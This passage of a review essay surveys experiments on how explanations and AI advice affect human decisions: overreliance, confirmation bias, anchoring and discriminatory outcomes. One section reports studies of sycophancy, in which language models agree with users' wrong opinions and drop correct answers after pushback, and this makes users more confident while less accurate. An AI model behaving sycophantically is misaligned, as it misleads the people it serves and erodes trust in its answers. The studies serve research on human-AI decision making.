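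In one 2020 experiment, which used one kind of decision, ratings failed to predict performance. That doesn't prove ratings are always useless, but it means the gap between feeling helped and deciding better doesn't necessarily need a psychological explanation. If ratings and accuracy measure different things, a change in the interface can easily raise one and not the other.

### Feeling informed about car prices

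*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tries to show experimentally how feeling informed could itself lead to worse decisions. In the experiment, 200 people recruited online in March 2025 judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Of these, 102 also saw a static SHAP explanation of how much each feature of the car had influenced the recommendation, while the other 98 saw no explanation. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy.

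The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs to provoke clear mistakes, so that it was right on only half of the cars. They counted the switches that RAIR and RSR are based on, as raw counts rather than shares of the opportunities. They call a switch a "positive consultation" when the AI leads someone to correct a wrong answer, and a "negative consultation" when it leads someone to give up a right one.

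On average, participants changed 0.60 answers from wrong to right and 0.995 from right to wrong, so about 62% of these changes were for the worse. Without feedback, both kinds of change probably felt the same. A participant who changed her answer five times might well report that the AI had helped her five times.

After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who had seen explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent (coefficient 0.19, p = .006). Those who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as much more competent and to hold it more responsible. Matschak and colleagues argue that this trust and shift in responsibility made people check less carefully.

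They used a mediation analysis, which splits the association between two variables into a direct part and indirect parts that run through other variables in between. Each indirect part is the product of the coefficients along its path. The coefficients below appear to be in standard deviations. The indirect figures for corrected answers are calculated here from the published coefficients.

| Path from perceived transparency | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
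|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 | 0.029 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 | 0.796 × 0.078 = 0.062 |
| Through responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 | 0.664 × 0.125 = 0.083 |
| Total | 0.173 | 0.174 |

For spoiled answers, the direct path is negative and the two indirect paths are positive. Matschak and colleagues interpret this to mean that transparency helps people notice bad advice but also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and that the second effect is larger. None of the separate paths to corrected answers was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that transparency encourages people to rely on the AI without helping them see when they should. They suggest that admitting a mistake takes more mental effort than deferring to the AI, and that transparency alone doesn't motivate people to make that effort.

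The bottom row makes this asymmetry doubtful. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent corrected more wrong answers and also changed more right answers to wrong ones, by practically the same amount, and both totals were significant. A significant path and a nonsignificant one don't necessarily differ from each other, and the researchers report no test of the difference. The proposed reason is also questionable, because a participant who sees that the AI disagrees with her doesn't know which of them is wrong, so it is unclear why switching would take more effort in one case than in the other.

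### What the analysis shows about cause

The study randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, so comparing the two groups can show what the explanations caused. The published correlations imply that, over the twelve cars, people with explanations changed about 0.3 more right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 0.1 more wrong answers, but neither difference is statistically significant.

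Nobody randomly assigned people to trust the AI or to hold it responsible, so the arrows from those attitudes to switching rest on correlations that could have arisen in other ways. Participants answered the questionnaire after the tasks, so switching may have shaped their answers. For example, someone who had changed several answers to match the AI could agree with the item "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation" simply because it described what she had done.

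A third factor could also affect both the attitudes and the switching, and might explain the apparent benefit of transparency. Before adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones (a correlation of 0.14). The direct path turns negative only when the analysis compares people with the same levels of trust and attributed responsibility. Suppose two participants trust the AI equally, but only one found its reasoning clear. The other must have another reason to trust it, perhaps that she knows nothing about cars, and people who know nothing about cars will probably switch more often anyway. Transparency would then seem to protect people from spoiling right answers even if it had no effect.

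Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives, in which trust and responsibility influenced each other or combined, and theirs fitted better. Neither alternative included an effect of switching on the attitudes. Even so, a good fit could not establish the direction of causation, because several causal models can often explain the same correlations. A stronger test would change one attitude directly, for example by telling a random half of participants that they alone were responsible for the final answer.

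The mediation result offers a plausible but unconfirmed reason why explanations sometimes increase overreliance. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people who find an AI transparent also tend to think it competent. The correlation between those ratings was 0.77, even though the AI was wrong about half of the cars.

### Does it matter if people like the tool?

A designer of these interfaces could reply that perceived usefulness still matters, because people stop using tools they dislike, and explanations can't improve decisions if nobody opens them.

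This is a reasonable argument when the tool improves decisions and people use it too little. Suppose a loan officer gets 60% of applications right alone and 64% with a tedious tool, which she uses for only half of her cases. Her overall accuracy is 62%. A more pleasant tool that raises her accuracy to only 63% would be better if she used it every time. But if the pleasant tool lowers her accuracy to 58%, encouraging her to use it more leads to more wrong decisions.

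The argument also depends on satisfaction leading to more use. Most experiments in this literature can't test that because participants must use the interface they are assigned. The mushroom experiment let people choose when to use the model, but the adjustable chart did not significantly raise satisfaction, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have used the model more if they had liked the explanation better.

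Whether people like a tool can matter even if it doesn't make them more accurate. The factory managers found the chat less mentally demanding than the dashboard, which is a benefit even though overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Designers can also learn from low ratings that an interface is confusing.

Dissatisfaction can be useful when it reflects a real weakness in the model. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, users of the weaker model were frustrated by explanations they could not respond to. Giving such users a few sliders might end their complaints without improving the model, and they would then have less reason to stop using it.

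## How do people's prior beliefs shape what they ask and what they accept?

People may also be satisfied with an explanation because it agrees with what they already thought. Suppose the loan officer is convinced that self-employed people tend to default, and a self-employed man applies for a loan. Her belief can affect what she asks an assistant about him, what it replies, which parts of the reply she accepts, and what she believes when she starts the next case.

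Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or accepting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It is easy to confuse with overreliance, because both can lead a person to make a wrong decision that the AI seems to support.

### Stubbornness and compliance

When the officer and the AI disagree, confirmation bias favors her own judgment and overreliance favors the AI's. If she wants to refuse the applicant and the AI correctly predicts that he will repay, confirmation bias would make her dismiss the prediction. If she rightly wants to approve him and the AI predicts a default, overreliance would make her give in. An officer who tends to keep her own decision therefore has a low RAIR and a high RSR, and one who tends to defer to the AI has the reverse. An interface that strengthens people's beliefs could reduce overreliance, but people would also correct fewer of their own mistakes.

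The errors are hardest to separate when the loan officer and the AI make the same mistake. If both favour refusing a loan to a man who would have repaid it, the AI may have made her more certain, or she may have ignored it. Her decision is the same either way, and RAIR and RSR exclude such cases. To tell whether the AI influenced her, researchers need to know what she believed beforehand and how firmly. Two-stage experiments record people's first answers, but few also record the general beliefs behind them.

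AI advice can also pull people away from their own judgement through anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a figure or suggestion one has already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants in a pathology task moved their estimates towards the AI's advice, and that the effect was stronger under time pressure. A loan officer with a long queue might similarly give up a sound judgement that she would have defended if she had more time.

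### Which question does she ask?

People usually test a hunch by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this the positive test strategy. They illustrate it with Peter Wason's 1960 task, in which participants try to work out an experimenter's rule for sets of three numbers. The experimenter tells them that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule, and they then propose other sets and learn whether each one fits.

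Someone who guesses "increasing by 2" will tend to use positive tests, which are sets that should fit if the guess is right, such as 6, 8, 10. A negative test would be a set that should not fit, such as 2, 4, 7. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so every set that increases by 2 fits it, and positive tests can never show that the guess is wrong. Participants often became confident after a series of positive tests.

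Klayman and Ha showed that other rules would have produced different results. The table shows which tests could disprove the guess "increasing by 2".

| Correct rule | How the guess relates to it | Test that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Negative only, such as 2, 4, 7 (fits the rule) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Positive only, such as 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) |
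| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps | Either, such as 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) or 4, 6, 2 (fits) |

The same applies to what-if editing. Suppose the officer suspects that the model refuses self-employed people who ask for more than £20,000. If it refuses all self-employed people, every large loan she tries for them will support her suspicion, and she will find this out only by trying a smaller one. If it refuses self-employed people who ask for large loans only when they also lack a credit history, she needs to try a large loan for one who has a credit history. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish positive testing from confirmation bias and consider positive testing a good general strategy that can mislead people in particular situations.

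They also report that people test more widely when they have enough attempts and no pressure to reach a quick verdict. In one version of Wason's task, the experimenter labelled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted the rule. Participants treated these as two rules to discover, ran positive tests of both, and were much more successful. Similarly, an officer could investigate both what the model approves and what it refuses.

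A user who already believes that self-employed people are more likely to default might change "employed" to "self-employed" and see the prediction flip to a default. She might mistake this for new evidence about self-employed people, when it shows only that the model also associates self-employment with default.

### Questions with an opinion in them

In a chat, people can put their beliefs into their questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people in the United States to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. They first recorded each person's attitude. Some people used a web search that listed articles, while others used a chat in which GPT-4 summarised the articles, with or without links. Everyone searched the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

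For each person, Sharma and colleagues calculated the percentage of queries that favoured the person's existing view minus the percentage that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the web search, 15.0 with the chat and 16.2 with the chat that had links. People in the chats made about 3.5 queries each, so the difference there is roughly one more confirming than opposing query for every two people. The researchers also noticed that people wrote longer and more opinionated queries in the chats, perhaps because a chat resembles talking to another person.

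People using the web search may have shown their bias when choosing which articles to open, which a count of queries would miss. On average, they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not. The chats also did not make people's essays more one-sided or measurably change their attitudes. But afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with two new articles, one on each side, on a five-point scale. Chat users rated the article that matched their views 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than the other, compared with 0.8 points for web search users.

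### How does the system answer?

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chat that favoured their own view and others one that opposed it. Confirming queries led by 42.9 points with the agreeable chat, compared with 15.6 with a neutral chat and 12.3 with the opposing one. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign all 223 participants from the same pool.

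Some of the increase may have come from people accepting what the chat offered. One participant eagerly said yes and asked for the arguments on one side. People also seemed worse at noticing bias in their favour than bias against them. They rated the opposing chat as significantly more biased against them than the neutral one, but their ratings of the neutral chat and the one that agreed with them did not differ significantly.

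In that experiment, the researchers had instructed the chat to take sides, but language models often agree with users without such instructions, a tendency called sycophancy. Sycophancy can affect the reasons a general-purpose assistant writes, but not the calculation in a what-if editor, because a loan model gives the same prediction whatever the officer thinks of the applicant.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, review several tests from 2025. In one, when users simply stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. In another, models abandoned a correct answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. In other experiments they review, agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their views, and people rated those chatbots as better.

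### Why agreement can mislead an unbiased person

Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable chatbot would mislead even a person with no confirmation bias if she treated its answers as independent evidence. The invented example below shows how.

Suppose 20% of self-employed applicants default, but a hundred officers know only that the rate is either 20% or 80%. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 80%. Sixty tell an assistant that the rate is high, and the other 40 tell it that the rate is low. Each then asks for one example of a past applicant.

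An unbiased assistant picks a real case at random, so there is a 20% chance that the applicant defaulted. Bayes' rule gives the officer's new belief that the default rate is high:

- After a default, it rises to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 86%.
- After a repayment, it falls to (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 27%.

Since repayments are more common, the average belief falls from 60% to 39%, which is closer to the truth.

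An agreeable assistant picks an example as though the officer's stated view were correct. The 60 officers who said the rate was high now have an 80% chance of hearing about a default, and their average belief that it is high rises to 74%. Among the 40 who said it was low, that average falls to 39%. The average across all 100 officers is still 60%, so they have learned nothing as a group, but both subgroups have become more confident in what they told the assistant. Batista and Griffiths prove that the group average always stays the same, provided that each person's probability of stating a possibility equals their belief in it. If an officer keeps asking and the assistant keeps choosing examples to match her first statement, her confidence will keep growing.

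### An agreeable chatbot in a guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, using a version of Wason's task where the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants first saw 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them three more numbers that were supposed to fit the rule. The groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions.

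| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show sets that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Show sets that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot were one-fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random sets. Their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was set up to confirm their guesses. The comparison with random sets was exploratory, but the difference was highly significant. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, which may have raised its success rate a little, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold difference.

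The evidence that contradicting people helps is weaker. People did better with the contradicting chatbot than with the ordinary one (p = .043), but not significantly better than with the confirming one. The contradicting chatbot's sets varied less than random ones. A set such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "increasing by 2" but still fits "increasing even numbers", so it might only have moved people to another wrong guess.

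Praise did not make the chatbot worse than it was without special instructions, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone. That choice would matter less to an officer who had the application in front of her. OpenAI has released models since GPT-5.1 that may choose examples differently.

### Which part of the answer does she accept?

People can learn different things from the same explanation. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on this, one with 607 laypeople and the other with 153 property professionals. Some participants saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw static feature importance.

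The laypeople decided whether to lend money to borrowers after reading about ten of their traits, such as patience and competitiveness. They judged ten borrowers without the AI, 20 new ones with it, and then the first ten again without it. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight they gave each trait before, during and after using the AI. This is one of the few designs that measure people's beliefs before they see an explanation.

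While people could see the explanations, they adjusted their reasoning towards the AI's, even where the two conflicted. They had originally given the most weight to agreeableness, which hardly affected the model's predictions. The explanations reduced that weight by 45% and more than tripled the weight people gave to competitiveness, which strongly affected the predictions. But the explanations also reduced the weight people gave to the prediction itself by 27%.

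Bauer and colleagues report that people showed confirmation bias when they updated their lasting beliefs about what matters, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. In a 2021 working paper, they describe the bias as their interpretation of an asymmetry in how beliefs changed.

The asymmetry can be rational. An estate agent with 20 years' experience has good reason to doubt an explanation in which balconies lower an apartment's price. She is biased only if she discounts it more than her experience justifies. The experiment with property professionals is the more relevant test of prior beliefs, because the researchers chose obscure traits for the laypeople to keep them from starting with strong beliefs.

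### Strong and weak intuitions

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI's predictions. Half the participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone and then again with an AI that was right on ten of them. For eight cases, they saw feature importance, and for the other eight, they saw two similar people from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

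People used their intuitions about the answer, about which features mattered, and about what AI systems are bad at. One participant who knew something about trucking ignored a prediction about a truck driver's income because it contradicted what they knew. People with weaker intuitions studied the explanation for signs of a mistake and tended to accept the prediction if they found none.

On 18 occasions, participants who saw feature importance gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI.

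- In eight cases, they said they had little idea of the answer.
- In six, they agreed with the explanation, and in at least three of these they had considered only some of the features.
- In four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the prediction anyway.

Some people did not reject a prediction even when they found fault with its explanation. Others reinterpreted the case to fit the prediction. One participant was surprised when the AI highlighted medical terms in a biography but predicted that the person was a professor, then accepted the prediction because the person could be a professor of medicine.

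### When a sound intuition catches a mistake

Intuition can also protect people from the AI's errors. In one case, the AI attributed a biography to a teacher, but the two similar biographies shown as examples belonged to professors. A participant noticed that all three mentioned the same kind of sophisticated art venues, and correctly overruled the AI. The examples provided the evidence, but the participant had to recognise what the venues had in common to use it.

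The table combines the results that Chen and colleagues published for both tasks.

| Who was right at first | Right in the end, with feature importance | Right in the end, with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the participant | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Only the AI | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Both | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Neither | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
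| All cases | 130 of 208 (62.5%) | 148 of 208 (71%) |

The examples helped people keep their own right answers but made them somewhat less likely to adopt the AI's right answers. They also helped when the participant's initial answer and the AI's answer were both wrong. With examples, people using the AI were more accurate overall than either the AI alone (62.5%) or participants alone (roughly 60%), a result known as complementary performance.

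The main reason may be that the examples, unlike a feature importance chart, showed when the AI was unreliable. In 23 of the cases where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both similar people, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. When its prediction was right, it had never been wrong about both similar people.

Participants' intuitions about features could also lead them away from correct answers. In a few cases, the participant and the AI were both right at first, but the participant then disputed a detail, such as the exact weight of a feature, and switched to a wrong answer.

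These results come from a small group, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory, and the improvement over working alone was clearer for biographies (p = .04) than for incomes (p = .07). Participants also judged every case twice, often without recognising it the second time, so they might have changed some answers even without the AI. The more useful finding is that the examples gave people facts about the task to compare with their own knowledge. The officer could make the same kind of comparison if the system showed her two similar self-employed applicants and whether they had repaid.

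### What does she carry to the next case?

After this applicant, the officer may have changed her beliefs about self-employed people, her opinion of the AI, or both.

Bauer and colleagues found evidence that explanations change people's beliefs about the task. When the laypeople judged the first ten borrowers again without help, those who had seen only predictions weighted the traits much as they had before, while those who had seen explanations had changed their weights. These changes also affected their behaviour in related tasks. An officer could therefore keep using what she learned from a chart, whether right or wrong, after the bank had removed the chart.

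One worry has been that people's early impressions of an AI last. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and others. People who first saw the AI perform well formed a more accurate picture of how it worked, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. People who first saw it make errors underestimated it. Participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the AI.

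Pesenti and colleagues tested whether this also happens when people correct a model's explanations so that developers can improve it. They showed participants blurred photographs, each with a box supposedly marking where a classifier had found a face. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, without a classifier. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move each box.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another, it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model was being updated, and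 all groups saw the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were correct.

In the table, agreement is the overlap between the model's box and the participant's, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy is the overlap between the participant's box and the real position of the face.

| Measure | Poor start | Steady | Good start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Within one session** | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
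| Agreement with wrong boxes on difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rated accuracy and trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **In the second of two sessions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement overall | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Rated accuracy and trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Within a session, people who saw many errors early were less likely to accept wrong boxes on difficult images. The gap was five points, or about half a standard deviation, calculated from the published averages and spread. That is not trivial, but it appeared only on difficult images, and overall accuracy was practically the same in every group. People's ratings of the model did not differ either, so they were probably unaware of the effect.

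Between sessions, the order had no significant effect on agreement. The group with a poor start agreed slightly more than the group with a good start, with a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference of about zero to four points. A bad first session is therefore unlikely to have left people with much lasting distrust. The researchers say the small differences in how accurately people handled correct and wrong boxes may be noise.

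In a paper published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of interaction. Their results make the earlier worry less pressing, at least for people who can correct a model and know when it has changed. But participants could see in each photograph whether the box was in the right place, so they depended little on their impression of the model.

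If a loan officer refuses a self-employed man, she won't find out whether he would have repaid, so she can't use the case to check the AI's prediction or to correct any wrong beliefs she has about the AI or self-employed applicants.

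## Do explanations make decisions more or less discriminatory?

If the loan officer's mistaken belief is about women or a racial minority instead of self-employed people, her errors become discrimination. Researchers usually measure this by comparing groups, for instance by checking whether the bank refuses a larger share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men.

An AI and its explanations can affect such a gap in several ways, and each would show up differently in an experiment.

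- The officer may apply a stereotype to the AI's advice. In that case, she would follow the same advice more readily for one group than for another.
- She may adopt a bias from the AI. Her own decisions would then lean the same way as the AI's, even after the bank had removed it.
- An explanation may expose a bias that she then corrects. She would overrule more of the AI's wrong refusals of women than she would have without the explanation, but no more of its right recommendations.

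Correction is the hardest of these to establish, because a gap between groups can close without anyone getting better at spotting errors.

### How a gap can close without better decisions

In this invented example, a loan officer judges 100 women and 100 men with an AI's help. Half of each group would repay. She initially approves 40 women and 60 men. After seeing an explanation suggesting that the AI is biased against women, she changes 20 decisions, approving 10 more women and 10 fewer men. The result depends on which decisions she changes.

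| Errors | Before | Half of the changes are right | All of the changes are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women refused who would have repaid (of 50) | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Men refused who would have repaid (of 50) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Women approved who default (of 50) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Men approved who default (of 50) | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Both sets of changes close the gap completely. In the middle column, five more creditworthy women get loans, but five more creditworthy men are refused. The officer has only moved errors from one group to the other, though some people would still call this fairer because women no longer bear more of the wrongful refusals. If an experiment reported only the gap, readers could not distinguish the two columns, and if it reported only accuracy, they would miss the change in the middle column.

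### The same risk score, used differently by race

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people respond differently to a risk score depending on a defendant's race. Their 554 online participants, who were not judges, estimated how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Everyone read short profiles that included race. Some also saw an unexplained score from a model that did not use race.

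Because both groups judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could calculate how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) ÷ (score − estimate without it)

If people estimate a 30% risk without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%, its influence is 0.5.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, it had about the same influence for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54, p = .02). Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a small difference in practice.

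People who saw the score also went above it more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white defendants (22%). Race did not significantly predict this once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as prior arrests and convictions. Black defendants in the data had more of these on average, and the score already included them, so participants were in effect counting them twice. An explanation showing that the score included prior convictions might discourage this double counting, but Green and Chen did not test one.

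The score still made people more accurate about defendants of both races. It also reduced the share of defendants they wrongly considered high-risk, and the reduction was a similar proportion of the possible improvement for each race. A tool can therefore help both groups even when people use it in a biased way.

### Does a bias outlast the AI?

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested whether people pick up a bias from an AI and keep it. Participants played hiring managers choosing between two candidates. They made 20 choices alone, then 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI, then 20 more alone. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. The analysis included 294 people recruited online, with roughly equal numbers of men and women.

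When the two candidates were a man and a woman, the program always recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half. Within each half, some people also saw a static counterfactual explanation, for example that the program would have recommended the other candidate if her education score had been higher. These explanations never mentioned gender and were false, because gender alone decided the recommendation in these pairs.

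People followed about 70% of the recommendations when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations made no significant difference to that rate. Only eight of the 294 participants reported noticing any systematic bias.

After the AI was removed, people who had seen no explanations chose more candidates of the gender it had favoured than they had at the start, while people who had seen explanations chose fewer. The two groups' shifts differed significantly (p = .003), but Kuhl and Bush did not report testing whether each shift differed from zero. They suggest that the explanations may have made people react against the AI, perhaps without being aware of its bias.

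The evidence for both shifts is weaker than the sample size suggests. The researchers counted only pairs whose total scores were tied, to keep qualifications from affecting the result. Only 130 people had seen such pairs both before and after using the program. The published spread of the scores implies that about 8% of pairs tied, or roughly one of the 14 mixed pairs in each phase. A typical person's shift would therefore depend on one or two choices before and one or two after. The final phase also came straight after the recommendations, in a session that lasted about half an hour, so the experiment cannot show how long a bias picked up from the program lasts.

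*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) describes a contrasting experiment by Wang and others, in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions. People continued to do so after the AI and its explanations were gone. It is too early to conclude that explanations protect people from an AI's bias or generally reverse it.

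### More overrides, but not better ones

An explanation can expose a bias only if people can see the bias in it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested what people do when an explanation points to gender. They asked 600 laypeople to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. The AI got six of them wrong, always in line with a gender stereotype, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

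The researchers trained two models that made the same 14 predictions using different kinds of words. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". Some participants saw static highlighting of the first model's influential words, some saw it for the second model's, and some saw no explanation.

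People rated the AI as much less fair when it highlighted gendered words (2.54 out of 5) than when it highlighted job-related ones (3.53). They also overruled it more often when the highlighted words were gendered. Gallaga puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas.

Despite the extra overrides, the ratio of correct overrides to incorrect ones did not improve with either kind of highlighting. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered highlights, and the differences were not statistically significant.

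The explanations changed how errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones. Gendered highlights halved this gap, from 19.3 points to 9.7. People mistook somewhat fewer female professors for teachers and somewhat more male ones, though neither change was clearly significant by itself. This closely resembles the middle column of the loan example. Job-related highlights widened the gap, as people accepted more of the stereotyped predictions.

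Participants who see "she" highlighted learn that the model may be treating women unfairly, which is a reason to doubt all of its predictions about women. But the highlight doesn't show whether a particular woman is a professor. Participants can correct an unfair error only if they can work out the right answer from something else in the biography or from their own knowledge.

People who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of its predictions, while those who gave it the highest overruled 31%. With gendered highlights, as fairness ratings fell, correct and incorrect overrides increased at about the same rate. The results depend on the 14 biographies, and Schoeffer and colleagues left out errors that went against the stereotype. With a model that made both kinds of error, countering the stereotype might have narrowed the gap less.

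### Showing people how biased the AI is

An explanation could instead describe the AI's bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that showed how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and how much each feature contributed. Participants could open a tooltip describing how each feature's bias affects people, so the chart was slightly interactive, but they could not edit a case or ask a question.

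The 48 participants were not experts. Each made parole decisions alone, then with recommendations, and also with recommendations and the chart, in varying order. The recommendations and charts were simulated. The researchers measured the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher. They report that this gap was significantly smaller with the chart than without any AI.

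Most of this improvement could be due to chance, because participants judged different numbers of cases in each condition. Someone who decides only four cases from each group may easily get three right in one and two in the other, a gap of 25 points, without being biased. Such chance gaps tend to be smaller when people judge more cases. The last column below shows the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, about the same accuracy as the participants.

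| Condition | Cases per group | Accuracy gap by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 27 points | 27 points |
| Recommendations only | 8 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendations and chart | 16 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study showed no significant problem with the unequal numbers. The calculation above suggests otherwise, at least for this measure. An experiment with the same number of cases in every condition would settle the question.

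Participants found the system less usable with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 with recommendations alone. Overall accuracy barely changed.

### Do professionals notice a discriminatory AI?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laypeople, and a recruiter or bank employee might be better at spotting unfair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission unit, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

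The professionals followed both systems equally often, which suggests that they could not tell which advice deserved more weight. It doesn't mean that they deferred to both, because they largely ignored the AI's advice, according to an earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024). The experiment compared fair and unfair advice, so it tests human oversight more than explanations.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a real recruitment platform. Human recruiters made candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those the AI made alone, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer outcomes. However, the study analyzed how people used the platform and did not test explanations, and recruiters may have deliberated more over some kinds of job than others.

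*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) gave 410 HR managers in Germany a recruiting dashboard with feature importance, counterfactual explanations or a summary of the model's criteria. It examined how the managers perceived and understood the system, but not whom they would have hired. The missing experiment would give professionals a biased AI with and without explanations and count their errors for each demographic group.

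### Should people see race or sex?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. Other features, called proxies, can stand in for it even when an interface leaves it out. For example, a model that isn't given an applicant's sex can still disadvantage graduates of women's colleges.

People who argue about showing protected attributes may mean that the AI uses the attribute, that the user sees it in the case, or that the explanation names it. The experiments combine these in different ways.

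| Experiment | Did the AI use it? | Could users see it? | Did an explanation show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | No, but it used criminal history, which is correlated with race | Yes | No explanation |
| Kuhl and Bush | Yes, gender | Yes, in photographs | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | One model used gendered words | Yes, in both versions | In one version |
| Goyal and colleagues | Gender in one version, university in the other | In one version | In one version |

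The best evidence for hiding race from users comes from Green and Chen. When a score was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced them more if the defendant was Black, even after the researchers accounted for criminal history. Hiding race would keep people from responding to it this way, but it would remove only part of the problem because they could still double-count prior convictions.

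The case for showing protected attributes depends on what happens when a model is biased through a proxy. Goyal and colleagues compared this with bias through the protected attribute itself, in a study where 350 people judged whether borrowers would repay on time. They added invented genders to real loan records so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid, then trained one model with gender and another with the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. About 59% of the participants also saw a static chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

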